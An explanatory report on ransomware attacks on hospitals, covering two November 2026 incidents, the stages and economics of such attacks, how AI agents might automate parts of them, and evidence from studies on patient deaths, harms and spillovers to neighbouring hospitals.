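# AI agents and the economics of ransomware attacks on hospitals

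## How a ransomware attack on a hospital works

Ransomware is malicious software that makes files or whole computer systems unusable until the victim pays a ransom. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026), it typically encrypts the data with a key that only the attacker knows. The term also covers the wider extortion business, in which attackers may steal data as well and threaten to publish it. Hospitals have more to lose than most businesses because doctors and nurses need computers to treat patients, and they cannot send every patient home while technicians rebuild the systems. Skilled criminals have done most of the work of these attacks by hand, which costs money and limits how many hospitals they can attack at once. AI agents, which are language models that operate computers with little human direction, could take over some of this work.

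### Two attacks in November 2026

On the evening of Saturday 21 November 2026, staff at the University Hospital of Guadeloupe lost their computers and telephones. They thought it was a technical fault until they found that someone had encrypted the hospital's databases (Antoniuk, 2026, *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital*). The hospital is the largest on a French Caribbean island of about 380,000 people. Its managers postponed some operations, consultations and scans for at least the rest of the week, suspended radiotherapy over safety concerns and cancelled Monday's chemotherapy. Three days after the attack, doctors still could not open patients' electronic records. Staff processed prescriptions by hand, and couriers carried paper between departments. Emergency care, dialysis and urgent heart procedures continued, and the island's emergency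 call centre was not affected (Baros, 2026, *CHU de Guadeloupe*).

Only the outside attack and the encryption of the databases are firmly established in this account. France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, said only that the incident appeared to involve ransomware, and its investigators were still examining whether the attackers had come in through an IT supplier that had reportedly been breached some months earlier. Antoniuk found no clear evidence either way on whether the attackers had taken patient data. The hospital's management said on the Monday that it had received no ransom demand. Ransomware normally leaves a note, so this is a little odd, and it is one reason to keep the word "suspected".

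Monadnock Community Hospital in Peterborough, New Hampshire, is much smaller, with 25 beds, and the public knows less about what happened there. Staff detected network trouble on the afternoon of 8 November. Ambulances began going elsewhere the next morning, and the diversion was still in effect on 3 December, according to EMS1's *Cyber incident puts N.H. hospital on diversion, stresses another* (2026). The emergency department stayed open during the first days, but the hospital cancelled major elective surgery and paused non-urgent laboratory tests and radiology, according to DysruptionHub's *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident* (2026). Cheshire Medical Center, in nearby Keene, received more patients as a result and asked ambulance crews to use hospitals further away when they could.

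DysruptionHub's reporter asked twice in that first week whether the outage had a cyber cause and got no clear answer. According to *Monadnock Community Hospital continues fight to restore systems* (McLaughlin, 2026), the hospital first told the public of a "cyber incident" on 16 November, eight days after the trouble began. Federal law enforcement is investigating. An outage of more than three weeks looks much like ransomware, but the hospital had not confirmed that by early December, so it would be premature to count it as a ransomware attack.

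### The stages of an attack and who carries them out

Often, one group writes the ransomware and another uses it to attack the hospital. In this arrangement, called ransomware-as-a-service, an operator maintains the ransomware, runs the related websites, and lets other criminals, called affiliates, use the ransomware for a share of the ransom. The affiliates carry out the attacks. Some buy access from an initial access broker, who breaks into networks and sells the entry, but many find their own way in. Some groups do everything themselves.

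The attack starts when someone gains access to the hospital's network. Common routes are a stolen password, a member of staff who opens a malicious email, an outdated machine that anyone can reach from the internet, or a supplier with a connection into the hospital. A broker who sells this access may care that the victim is a hospital only because it affects the price. The theory that the attackers in Guadeloupe got in through a supplier would fit such a sale, because several months passed between the reported break-in at the supplier and the attack on the hospital, but this is only an inference from the timing.

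The affiliate then takes over. The first machine, which might be a receptionist's PC, is seldom very useful by itself, so the affiliate moves from it to others, gaining the access rights of more senior users, until it can reach the servers that hold patient records and backups. This stage, called lateral movement, probably takes more judgement than any other, because each hospital's network has developed differently and the intruder has to work out how it fits together. How far the intruder gets also depends on the network. Baros reports that the damage in Guadeloupe centred on the hospital's Chauvel site, and that the director said the new building at Belle-Plaine was easier to manage because its systems were designed in a way that made intrusion much harder, though this is management's own account from two days into the crisis.

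Before encrypting anything, the affiliate usually copies files out of the network. A hospital with good backups might refuse to pay for a decryption key but still fear the publication of its patients' records, so the theft gives the attacker a second threat. Combining encryption with the threat of publication is called double extortion. The American Hospital Association reports that a significant number of the hacks in 2024 and 2025 combined ransomware with data theft. According to the College of American Pathologists, the ransomware group LockBit published 61 gigabytes of data from the Simone Veil hospital in Cannes after the hospital refused to pay.

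Some attackers skip the encryption and only threaten to publish the stolen data, which is called data extortion. An apparent case came to light in the same week as the Guadeloupe attack. A group calling itself Scarlettgroup threatened to publish medical records it said it had taken from Bordeaux University Hospital. Antoniuk reports that the hospital had not confirmed the theft and said patient care was continuing as normal. It therefore matters a great deal to patients whether the affiliate goes on to encrypt the hospital's systems.

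The affiliate then encrypts the hospital's data by running the operator's software on as many machines as possible at about the same time, generally after trying to destroy the backups. For many hospitals, this is the first sign of an intrusion. The Guadeloupe outage began on a Saturday evening and the one at Monadnock on a Sunday afternoon. Two cases are too few to show a pattern, but attackers have an obvious reason to prefer weekends, when fewer technicians are on hand to disconnect machines.

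The attackers then demand payment, usually in a note on the affected machines that gives a deadline and a way to contact them. The operator typically provides one site for negotiating and another for publishing the data of victims who refuse to pay. Either the affiliate or the operator negotiates. The hospital may be represented by lawyers, an insurer and a hired negotiator, who often ask the attackers to decrypt a few files to prove that the key works. If the hospital pays, the operator and the affiliate divide the money. Managers at the Guadeloupe hospital ruled out paying before they had received any demand.

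The hospital has to restore its own systems, whether or not it has a key. Technicians have to check each system for malware before they reconnect it, and staff then have to enter the notes they made on paper during the outage. Guadeloupe's managers expected this to take several days but did not say when normal work would resume. Monadnock's experience suggests some caution about such estimates. Its telephones were back by 16 November, according to *Monadnock Community Hospital restores phone network; other systems stay down* (McLaughlin, 2026), and its managers hoped to bring back cancelled services by the end of the month. They missed that date. On 1 December they announced only that "several internal programs", which were smaller ones, were working again, and they no longer offered a timeline.

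### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model that runs tools and commands in a loop, chooses its next step based on the results, and pursues a goal with little human direction. Criminals automated parts of their work long before language models existed, so an automated attack doesn't necessarily involve an AI agent.

A script is a list of commands that a programmer fixed in advance. The program that encrypts a hospital's files is similar, processing files very quickly and in the same way everywhere. But if a script uses the wrong name for the hospital's backup server, it fails, and a person has to investigate.

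A chatbot that only gives advice can explain an error message and suggest what to try, but somebody must still type the command, watch what happens and ask the next question. The advice may let a less skilled person do the job, but the job still takes up that person's time, which limits how many attacks an affiliate can run at once.

With an agent, the model issues a command, reads the output and picks the next command, and it can continue for hours. One person could then supervise several intrusions. The distinction between agents and other tools is not perfectly sharp, since a script can call on a language model at one step, and a cautious user can insist on approving everything an agent does. For the economics, the useful measure is how many hours of skilled attention an attack still needs, which differs a lot between stages. Encryption already needed little. Lateral movement and negotiation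 have been done by hand, and so has restoration, where the hospital's own technicians, much like the attackers, have to make sense of an unfamiliar network after it has been damaged. An agent could in principle help the technicians too.

### Which hospital systems fail together

Campus Safety's *14 Ways Cyberattacks Impact Hospitals and 13 Ways to Prevent and Remedy* lists the systems a hospital can lose. The table pairs the main ones with what happened in particular attacks, including an earlier attack on the University of Vermont Medical Center described in *Cyberattacks on hospitals are growing threats to patient safety, experts say* (Wetsman, Dwyer and Herndon, 2023).

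| System | What its loss stops or delays |
|---|---|
| Electronic patient records | Staff cannot look up a patient's history, allergies, drug interactions or treatment protocol. |
| Imaging | Routine scans wait. Guadeloupe postponed imaging tests, and Monadnock put elective radiology on hold. |
| Laboratory | Results come late, which can be fatal in conditions such as streptococcal sepsis. Monadnock's laboratory gave priority to urgent tests and to patients already in its care. |
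| Drug dispensing | Patients may get their medicines late, and staff find it harder to notice theft from the drug cabinets. |
| Patient monitoring | Nurses lose the remote display of heart rhythms and other signs, so the hospital needs more people to watch patients. |
| Radiotherapy | Staff cannot reach the treatment plan. One cancer patient in Vermont went a week without radiation. |
| Telephones and email | Departments cannot reach one another, or patients. Guadeloupe turned to couriers. |

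A hospital's computer systems fail together in a ransomware attack partly because they share a network, servers and logins, and partly because they depend on one another's data. A doctor orders a blood test in the patient record, the laboratory returns the result to the record, and the drug cabinet may release a medicine based on an order placed there. A laboratory analyser that still works is of limited use if staff cannot see its results. Telephones can fail too, because many hospitals now run them over the computer network, so staff tend to lose the obvious substitute for the record system at the same time.

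Paper charts replace only some of what an electronic record system does. They don't, for example, warn staff that two drugs interact. In 2024, when ransomware shut down the records of Ascension, a Catholic chain of about 140 US hospitals, two nurses complained that they had lost the record system's safety checks and easy access to test orders and results, according to Health Data Management's *Cyberattacks are undermining patient care and their trust*.

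A hospital can also cause part of the outage itself, because technicians who discover an intruder may switch off healthy systems to stop the attack from spreading. JPS Health Network in Fort Worth, Texas, reported an outage in August 2026 and said four days later that it had taken systems offline itself, according to DysruptionHub. Switching systems off is often sensible, but it means that the length of a hospital's downtime (the period in which it works without its normal computers) depends partly on how cautious the defenders are, not only on the damage the attackers do.

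### How many attacks there are

A team led by Hannah Neprash at the University of Minnesota built the Tracking Healthcare Ransomware Events and Traits (THREAT) database, the best historical record for the United States. *Ransomware attacks on America's health care systems more than doubled* (McDill, 2023) reports that the database contains 374 ransomware attacks on health care providers from 2016 to 2021. The yearly number rose from 43 to 91, and 44% of the attacks disrupted care. Clinics were the most frequent victims, followed by hospitals.

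In *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*, McGlave, Nikpay and colleagues (2023) matched the database to 4,531 general hospitals and found that 163, about 3.6%, had suffered an attack in the six years. Nearly three quarters of the attacks on hospitals affected patient care in some way. Monadnock would have been an unusual victim in that period because it is a critical access hospital, a federal category for small and mostly rural hospitals. These made up 6.1% of the attacked hospitals, compared with 30.5% of the rest.

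THREAT combines data from HackNotice, a company that tracks breaches, with reports to the federal government. McGlave and colleagues think it unlikely that both sources missed many hospital attacks, because a missed attack would have had to receive no news coverage at all. They expect more gaps among small medical practices. A larger limitation for this report is that the database includes only successful attacks, so a rise from 43 to 91 could mean that criminals tried more often or that they got better at it.

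The newest count covers cyberattacks of any kind, not only ransomware. The Health Management Academy, an organisation for US health system executives, found 65 that publicly disrupted patient care between January 2022 and September 2026. *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022* (Van Alstin) reports 11 in 2022, 21 in 2023, 13 in 2024, 12 in 2025 and eight in the first nine months of 2026. Hospitals switched to paper or other backup procedures in 58 of the 65 attacks, postponed surgery, treatment or appointments in 28, and diverted ambulances in 26. Twenty-one attacks hit two or more hospitals at once.

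The number of disruptive attacks peaked in 2023, and the 2026 figure implies a pace of about 11 a year. Health care data breaches reported to federal regulators rose for a third straight year in 2025, to 776, but attackers can steal records without disrupting care, so the breach figures don't show that hospitals are shutting down more often. Whatever AI agents have done to extortion in general, the Academy's count showed no surge in hospital disruptions through the end of September 2026. However, the numbers are small, and the count stops before the attacks of November.

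Official breach reports also miss some attacks entirely. US law requires hospitals to report compromised patient data to the health department, but not cancelled operations or diverted ambulances, so an attack that locks the computers without exposing records may never enter the federal breach tracker. The public list includes only breaches that affect 500 people or more, according to the Maryland Health Care Commission. The Academy checked its own list of attacks on hospitals and other care providers against the tracker and found as many as one in five missing, even after allowing victims a year to investigate and report.

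The Academy's method, by contrast, undercounts disruptions. It relies on news coverage and hospitals' own statements, so it misses disruptions that nobody made public, and the Academy itself says that the true number is higher. It also leaves out attacks on suppliers, so its count of 65 would not include an American equivalent of the 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, a pathology firm that serves several London hospitals. Those hospitals had to delay surgery and appeal for more type O blood because they could not match donations to patients.

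## What happens to patients in the attacked hospital

Counts of cancelled operations and diverted ambulances do not show how many patients came to harm. Some harm seems likely, but economists had reason to doubt it because much hospital treatment does patients no measurable good. *Hacked to Pieces*, a 2023 working paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, cites a study of heart patients who received less intensive treatment while senior cardiologists were away at conferences but died no more often than usual. A study of nursing strikes, however, found a large rise in deaths, and a ransomware attack could plausibly resemble either situation.

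The best evidence comes from the published version of the same paper, *Hacked to Pieces* (*American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, 2026). Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay linked their THREAT database of attacks to claims from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. A claim is the hospital's bill, and it shows when the patient arrived and left, and whether they left alive. The claims run from 2016 to 2021 and cover everyone in traditional Medicare, but not people in private Medicare plans. Of the attacks in the database, 74 hit hospitals.

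### How the study isolates the effect of an attack

Attackers do not pick hospitals at random. According to the appendix to Neprash and colleagues' paper, the attacked hospitals were larger than similar hospitals in the same states, and 3.1% of their Medicare inpatients died in hospital in 2019, compared with 2.7% at the other hospitals. Comparing death rates directly would therefore attribute to the attacks a difference that already existed.

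The authors rely instead on the timing of each attack. They checked whether ten features of a hospital in one week, such as its admissions, revenue and death rate, predicted when in the year an attack would come, and none did. For patient numbers they then used an event study, which compares outcomes week by week before and after an event in affected and unaffected groups. The working paper sets out the equation, which looks like this in slightly simplified notation:

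Y(h,a,t) = α(h) + γ(t) + I(τ) + Σ δ(τ) × [Attacked(h) × I(τ)] + ε

Y is an outcome, such as the number of admissions, at hospital h in calendar week t, in the dataset built around attack a. α(h) is the hospital's usual level, and γ(t) accounts for whatever affected all hospitals that week, which matters a lot because the period includes the Covid-19 pandemic. I(τ) marks the week relative to the discovery of the attack, from five weeks before to four weeks after, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The quantity of interest is δ(τ), the gap between attacked and comparison hospitals in week τ, relative to the gap in the week before the attack.

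The study uses two comparison groups. The first is general hospitals in the same state but outside the attacked hospital's referral region, the area within which patients normally travel for specialist care. Hospitals inside the region would make a poor comparison because they receive the diverted patients. The published version narrows this group from 1,926 hospitals to 873 that more closely resemble the attacked ones. The second group is hospitals that were themselves attacked at least five weeks later. Their advantage is that they are the same kind of victim, but most of the attacks came in 2020 and 2021, so few such hospitals are available as comparisons for the later attacks.

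### How far patient numbers fall

Emergency, inpatient and outpatient volume fell by 17–24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks, according to the published paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients*. These are averages across attacks that varied widely in severity. Monadnock was still diverting ambulances after more than three weeks, so its recovery would count as slow.

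In the working paper, McGlave and colleagues found that attacked hospitals treated 26% fewer people who arrived by ambulance. Outpatient imaging fell further than any other service, and Medicare revenue from it dropped 44%. The entire fall in admissions came from non-elective patients, whose stays were unplanned. This is a little surprising, because hospitals often announce that they have cancelled planned surgery. The number of clinicians at work did not change.

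Lost paperwork probably explains little of the fall, because nearby hospitals became busier at the same time. These data alone can't distinguish a patient the hospital never treated from one it treated without filing a claim.

A separate study supports the rough size of the drop but not its timing. Abouk and Powell (2024), in *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals*, examined eight attacks that disrupted 15 hospitals in California between 2014 and 2020. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that emergency visits and admissions at those hospitals fell by about 8% in the week after the attack and later by about 16%. With only eight attacks, one or two slow recoveries could explain why the drop grew.

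The fall was smaller in England during WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself around the world on 12 May 2017 until a researcher stopped it that evening. It infected 34 NHS trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared the change in daily activity at infected trusts with the change at the others. Infected trusts admitted about 6% fewer patients a day over the following week, with emergency admissions down 4% and planned admissions down 9%. They also cancelled about 13,500 outpatient appointments. Across the whole service, NHS England identified at least 139 cancellations among patients urgently referred for possible cancer.

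The English hospitals lost more planned work than emergency work, the reverse of the American result. This may be partly because only five of the infected trusts diverted emergency ambulances.

### Deaths among patients already in the hospital

Deaths are harder to study than admissions because a hospital that turns ambulances away changes the mix of patients it treats. Its death rate could rise simply because milder cases went elsewhere. Neprash and colleagues therefore focus on people who were already inpatients on the day the hospital discovered the attack, since their admission could not have been a response to it.

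Their method is a difference-in-differences equation, again in simplified notation:

Died = α(h) + γ(t) + b₁ × Inside + b₂ × Attacked + b₃ × (Inside × Attacked) + c × X + ε

Inside equals 1 for a patient who was in a hospital when the attack began, and 0 for one admitted in the five weeks before it who had already left or died. Attacked equals 1 if the patient was at the attacked hospital. X stands for the patient's age, sex, race, chronic illnesses, diagnosis and type of care. α(h) is again the hospital's usual level, and γ(t) now covers the day of the week, the month and the year.

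Patients who are still in hospital are sicker than those who have gone home, because serious illness means a longer stay. This is true at every hospital, so the equation subtracts the gap in death rates at the comparison hospitals from the gap at the attacked hospital. In an example with invented numbers, 3% of finished stays at the comparison hospitals ended in death, while 6% of the patients still there later died in hospital, a gap of 3 points. If the gap at the attacked hospital is 4.3 points, the estimated effect of the attack, b₃, is 1.3 points.

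The actual estimates changed between the two versions of the paper.

| Comparison hospitals | Working paper, 2023 | Published paper, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same state, different region | up 0.77 points (20.7%), P = 0.07 | up 1.27 points (34%), P < 0.01 |
| Attacked at least five weeks later | up 1.2 points (36.0%) | up 1.40 points (38%), P < 0.01 |

The same-state estimate grew by more than half and went from marginally to strongly significant, probably because the comparison hospitals were more closely matched. Closer matching is sensible, but a result that changes this much with the choice of comparison hospitals calls for some caution. Reassuringly, the later-attacked group gave a similar estimate both times. Leaving out all information about individual patients lowers the published same-state estimate only from 1.27 to 1.18 points.

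The published 34% increase probably overstates the relative rise in risk for patients who were in the hospital during the attack. It is 1.27 percentage points divided by 3.74%, the average death rate in the whole sample, and most of the people in that sample had left before the attack. In the comparison hospitals, patients still there at the time of the attack had a death rate 2 to 3 points higher than the others before any adjustment, so their normal death rate was probably between 5% and 6%. Relative to that rate, the attack raised patients' risk of death by perhaps a fifth to a quarter. The percentage-point increase avoids this problem and is the better figure to apply to other hospitals.

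The effect was larger where the disruption was worse, as one would expect if the outages were causing the harm. In the working paper, McGlave and colleagues found that mortality rose by 1.28 to 1.87 points in the 31 attacks where news coverage mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care. Among Black patients in all the attacks, it rose by 2.20 to 2.27 points. McGlave and colleagues connect this with earlier research in which Black patients fared worse than white patients when hospitals were under strain. Patients admitted during the first week of an attack also died more often, by about half a point, but the researchers warn that the hospital's choice of whom to admit could affect this result.

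*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a systematic review by Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), gives the published paper's estimate of 69–76 deaths among Medicare patients over the six years, or about one a month. An earlier estimate from the same research was 42–67 deaths (SecureWorld, 2024). Dividing either range by the matching rise in risk gives about 5,400 exposed patients, so the total went up because the estimated risk did. Deaths among patients outside traditional Medicare would add to the total.

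### Extra deaths, or the same deaths in a different place

In-hospital mortality counts only deaths before discharge. Many older patients leave hospital for a nursing home or a hospice, and some of them die there within days. If an outage delays their discharge because staff cannot send the records or arrange the transfer, they die in the hospital instead. The in-hospital death rate then rises without any additional deaths. Straw and colleagues offer some anecdotal support for this kind of delay, quoting a clinician who needed six hours during an outage to move one patient to comfort care and get orders for morphine.

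In the working paper, McGlave and colleagues found no increase in the share of patients who died within 30 days, in the hospital or elsewhere, and no increase in readmissions. Taken at face value, this seems to weaken the claim that ransomware kills people.

However, the 30-day estimates are very imprecise. With same-state comparison hospitals, the estimated rise is 0.17 points with a standard error of 0.51, so the 95% range runs from about −0.8 to +1.2 points. That range includes both zero and the full 0.77-point rise in in-hospital deaths estimated with the same comparison group. The estimate with later-attacked hospitals, 0.29 points, is just as uncertain. The check therefore can't establish whether the attacks caused extra deaths or only changed where patients died.

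The working paper is also unclear about when the 30-day period for counting deaths starts. The main text starts it at discharge, while the note under the results table starts it at admission. If the period starts at admission, a patient who had already been in hospital for four weeks when the attack began had nearly used up the 30 days, and a death the following week would not count. If it starts at discharge, a delayed discharge extends the time in which a death counts.

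The published appendix does not clear this up. It has no 30-day mortality result for the attacked hospitals. A note to its table on neighbouring hospitals refers to mortality "within 30-days of admission", but the table contains only in-hospital deaths. The published abstract also mentions only in-hospital mortality.

Length of stay is a more direct test. The working paper measures it only for patients who went home, and for them it seems not to have changed. This leaves out the patients who matter most here, those discharged to nursing homes and hospices.

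Delayed discharges probably explain some of the rise in deaths but are unlikely to explain all of it, because more than one in every hundred inpatients would have to die in hospital after narrowly missing a discharge. Straw and colleagues report that the published paper also finds larger effects in intensive care, where few patients are about to leave. Some of the extra deaths are probably real, but the published estimate of 1.27 to 1.40 percentage points may be too high. *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026) reports that Neprash's team now has a grant for a study that includes the long-term effects on patients.

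### What 74 attacks can and cannot establish

The published same-state analysis covers 278,301 hospital stays, but all the patients in one attack go through the same outage, so they are not independent evidence. The analysis therefore groups the errors by attack, which makes the effective sample closer to 74. The resulting 95% range for the 1.27-point estimate is roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points, or about 20 to 115 deaths among the roughly 5,400 exposed patients.

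Two attacks were much larger than the rest, those on the Universal Health Services chain and the Hackensack health system. When Neprash and colleagues leave them out, the estimates fall only slightly, to 1.15 and 1.26 points, but the first is then significant only at the 10% level. The result therefore doesn't come mainly from these two attacks, but the estimates are not very precise, and findings for subgroups of patients or attacks must be even less so.

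If an attack hits a hospital with 200 Medicare inpatients, a rise in mortality of 1.2 percentage points would mean 2.4 extra deaths (200 × 0.012). The published estimates give 2.5 or 2.8, and the 95% range above gives 0.8 to 4.3.

This calculation assumes that the 200 people are already inpatients when the attack begins and are about as old and as ill as the Medicare patients in the study. Younger patients die less often, so their death rate would presumably rise less. It also assumes that the attack is of average severity and that hospitals and attackers have not changed much since 2021. That last assumption is doubtful, but it is hard to say whether the changes would raise or lower the figure. The 2.4 deaths include only those inside the hospital, and some of these patients might have died elsewhere without the attack. The figure leaves out patients who arrived after the attack started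 and those whom ambulances took to another hospital.

The number is also small compared with the deaths expected without an attack. At a normal death rate of 5% or 6%, about 11 of the 200 patients would die anyway, and chance alone would often change that by three in either direction. A hospital's managers could examine their figures in good faith after an attack and see nothing unusual.

### Studies that found no rise in deaths

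Ghafur and colleagues reported no difference in mortality during WannaCry. This does not necessarily contradict the American result, because they counted only deaths in accident and emergency departments, and most hospital deaths happen on the wards. They estimated the difference in these deaths between infected and other trusts at zero a day, with a 95% range of −0.1 to 0.1. The average trust had only 0.3 such deaths a day, so the estimate is compatible with an increase of up to a third. They also call mortality a crude measure of harm.

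*Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, a later analysis of English hospitals, found higher mortality at trusts that WannaCry affected, but the attack is unlikely to have caused it. After adjustment for other differences, these trusts had a standardised mortality index about 7 points higher in 2017 than the rest. Such indices usually set the expected number of deaths at 100, so one bad week could raise a whole year's index by 7 points only if deaths in that week nearly quintupled. More likely, trusts with neglected computers also had other problems.

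Another negative finding is weaker for the same reason. Straw and colleagues describe a study by Zhao and others that compared patient volume, injury severity, length of stay and mortality between years with and without a ransomware attack, and found no difference. A few weeks of higher risk would barely change an annual figure.

### Harms other than death

Most patients survive an attack on their hospital, but some get worse care. Straw and colleagues searched five databases for studies of cyberattacks that affected care. They found 59, from 13 countries, describing 132 distinct harms. They then searched 3,408 health forums on Reddit for posts about attacks and found another 184 harms. The total of 316 counts reported harms, not injured patients, and can't be used to estimate how common each harm is.

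The paper identifies two groups at particular risk, one of which is patients for whom minutes or hours matter, such as those with strokes, cardiac arrest or major injuries. In one post, a staff member described a four-hour wait for troponin, the blood test doctors use to detect a heart attack.

The other group is people who depend on digital systems for routine treatment and can deteriorate quickly without it. A patient with diabetes may lose access to glucose sensors at home, become seriously ill, and then arrive at a hospital that cannot process blood tests properly. When one cancer service lost its systems, visits for infusions such as chemotherapy initially fell by 63%. Elsewhere, doctors had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. During the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service, five patients had their radiotherapy interrupted partway through a course, which gives a tumour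 time to regrow. This harm might take months or years to appear, and no count of deaths during the attack would include it.

Some of the most useful evidence is about ordinary care. Among patients with hip fractures, the share who developed pressure ulcers in hospital rose from 2.1% before one attack to 3.1% afterwards. Pressure ulcers develop when staff do not move a patient often enough, so the rise looks like a sign that nurses had too little time, although a before-and-after comparison at one service can't rule out other causes. Elsewhere, nurses gave patients bells and whistles to use in place of call buttons that had stopped working.

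The review has weaknesses. Forty of its 59 studies are qualitative, many of them accounts by staff of what happened at their own hospital, and anonymous posts cannot be checked. The authors were also looking for harm, which made them more likely to find it. But harm may also be underreported, because staff normally report safety incidents through a computer system that the attack may have disabled. Ghafur and colleagues raise the same problem about WannaCry. The National Audit Office recorded no reports of patient harm from NHS organisations, which is less reassuring if staff had no working way to report it. Some people on Reddit said their employers had discouraged them from reporting problems.

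### Why a single death is hard to attribute

Public discussion of ransomware tends to focus on individual deaths, and one of the best known followed the September 2020 attack on Düsseldorf's university hospital. The hospital could not accept emergency patients, so an ambulance took a seriously ill woman to another city, and she died. The attackers had apparently meant to hit the affiliated university, to which they addressed the ransom note. *When Hospitals Go Dark* (2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that the attackers handed over the decryption key without further demands when the police told them that lives were at risk, but the woman was already dead.

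News outlets reported that the delay had killed the patient. German prosecutors investigated her death as a possible negligent homicide but did not establish that the delay caused it. They would have needed to show that she would have lived if the ambulance had gone to Düsseldorf, and she was so ill that she might well have died there too.

It is much easier to show that delays are dangerous on average than to show that a delay killed a particular patient. NCC Group's *Understanding the impact of ransomware on patient outcomes* cites research which found that Medicare patients who had a heart attack during a marathon, when closed roads slow ambulances down, were more likely to die within 30 days. This supports the conclusion that the delays killed some patients, even though nobody could say which of them would have survived on an ordinary day. The Medicare study of ransomware likewise estimates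 about 70 extra deaths without identifying any of them.

The death of a baby in Alabama is more directly linked to the failed computers. In 2019, a ransomware attack disabled systems at Springhill Medical Center in Mobile, including the display that showed fetal heart rates at the nurses' station. The mother's lawsuit alleged that staff therefore missed signs of the baby's distress. The baby was born with severe brain damage and died nine months later. In text messages that became part of the case, the doctor who delivered the baby wrote that she would have performed a caesarean if she had seen the readings.

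This evidence is unusually good because it connects a missing screen to a specific decision. But the doctor wrote knowing the outcome, and the readings might have looked less clear during labour. An earlier caesarean might also have come too late, depending on when the injury occurred. The hospital denied responsibility, and the two sides settled out of court, according to SecureWorld, so no court ruled on whether the attack had caused the death.

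## How harm reaches nearby hospitals and shared services

A ransomware attack can also harm people who don't use the attacked hospital. If ambulances start going elsewhere, as they did when Monadnock's computers failed, neighbouring hospitals have to treat more patients with the same staff and beds. Attackers can also disrupt many hospitals without breaking into any of them, by shutting down a company they all depend on, such as a laboratory. Economists call these effects spillovers, or externalities. They matter for hospital security because the organisation that could have prevented the attack doesn't pay for most of them.

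### A month of diverted patients in San Diego

On 1 May 2021, ransomware disabled the patient records and imaging systems of Scripps Health, which ran four acute hospitals in San Diego County, California, and treated about a quarter of the county's inpatients. The disruption lasted four weeks. In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) studied two hospitals of a neighbouring system, UC San Diego Health, whose computers worked normally throughout. They compared 19,857 emergency visits across three four-week periods, before, during and after the attack.

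| At the two neighbouring hospitals | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals in four weeks | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left before a clinician saw them | 2.6% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Median wait for a treatment place | 21 min | 31 min | 23 min |
| Median time in the emergency department, patients later admitted | 10.2 hours | 13.7 hours | 11.3 hours |
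| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

Visits rose by 15%, and ambulances brought about two thirds of the additional patients. The median wait rose by only ten minutes, but a quarter of patients waited at least 89 minutes during the attack, compared with 62 minutes before it. Crowding may also have spread from one hospital to the next. The combined time that San Diego's hospitals spent diverting ambulances rose from 27 to 47 hours a day, although part of this increase presumably came from the Scripps hospitals themselves.

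The number of stroke patients rose most. Stroke alerts, which summon a specialist team, rose from 59 to 102 (the paper's table has 103), and confirmed strokes more than doubled. The extra patients would presumably have gone to Scripps if not for the attack, since several of its hospitals were stroke centres. If the county's other hospitals had shared all of Scripps's patients in proportion to their size, each would have received about a third more patients, close to the actual rise in ambulance arrivals. The rise in strokes was much larger, perhaps because both UC San Diego hospitals are within a mile of a Scripps hospital, and perhaps partly by chance.

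Stroke patients who reached the two hospitals did not wait longer for treatment. The median time from arrival to a brain scan was 18 minutes during the attack and 19 minutes before it. These figures do not include any extra time patients spent in the ambulance.

The study has no comparison group, and visits were still about 10% above their pre-attack level in the month after the attack. They may have been rising anyway, perhaps because people were returning to hospitals as the pandemic eased. If the baseline is the average of the months before and after, the attack added about 10% to visits and 29% to ambulance arrivals, and strokes were still up by 88%. The basic finding still holds, and it matches what staff remember. Christopher Longhurst, a co-author and UC San Diego's chief medical officer, said of the surge, "We lived through it" (Michigan Public, 2023).

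### Cardiac arrests at the same two hospitals

Pham, Loo and colleagues (2024) looked for injury to patients, which crowding alone does not establish. In *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes*, they studied cardiac arrest patients at the same hospitals over the same three periods. Of the 78 cardiac arrests, 44 happened outside hospital. They counted a neurological outcome as good if the patient survived with at most moderate disability.

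| Cardiac arrests outside hospital | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| Survived to leave hospital | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Survived with a good neurological outcome | 4 (40%) | 1 (4.5%) | 5 (42%) |
| 95% confidence interval for a good outcome | 12–74% | 0.1–23% | 15–72% |

Pham and colleagues report the fall from 40% to 4.5% as statistically significant (P = 0.02), but it rests on four patients who recovered well before the attack and one who did during it. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these rates, so those in the table are exact binomial intervals calculated from the patient counts, and they are very wide. Including patients from the month after the attack makes the result more convincing. Before and after the attack, 9 of 22 patients recovered well, compared with 1 of 22 during it, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1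 time in 100.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. Four of the 22 patients from the attack period survived, and survival did not differ significantly between the three periods. Three of the four survivors had serious neurological damage, which might be expected if help had reached them later.

Pham and colleagues also used four years of earlier data to forecast how many cardiac arrests the two hospitals would see in May 2021. They forecast 12 arrests outside hospital (95% interval 6.0 to 18.8), and the hospitals received 24. For all arrests, they forecast 27 (95% interval 17.0 to 37.4), and there were 41. The two hospitals therefore saw unusually many cases, but these figures don't measure survival. Across the whole county, arrests outside hospital rose only from 225 to 258, which was not a significant change, so most of the extra patients had probably been diverted.

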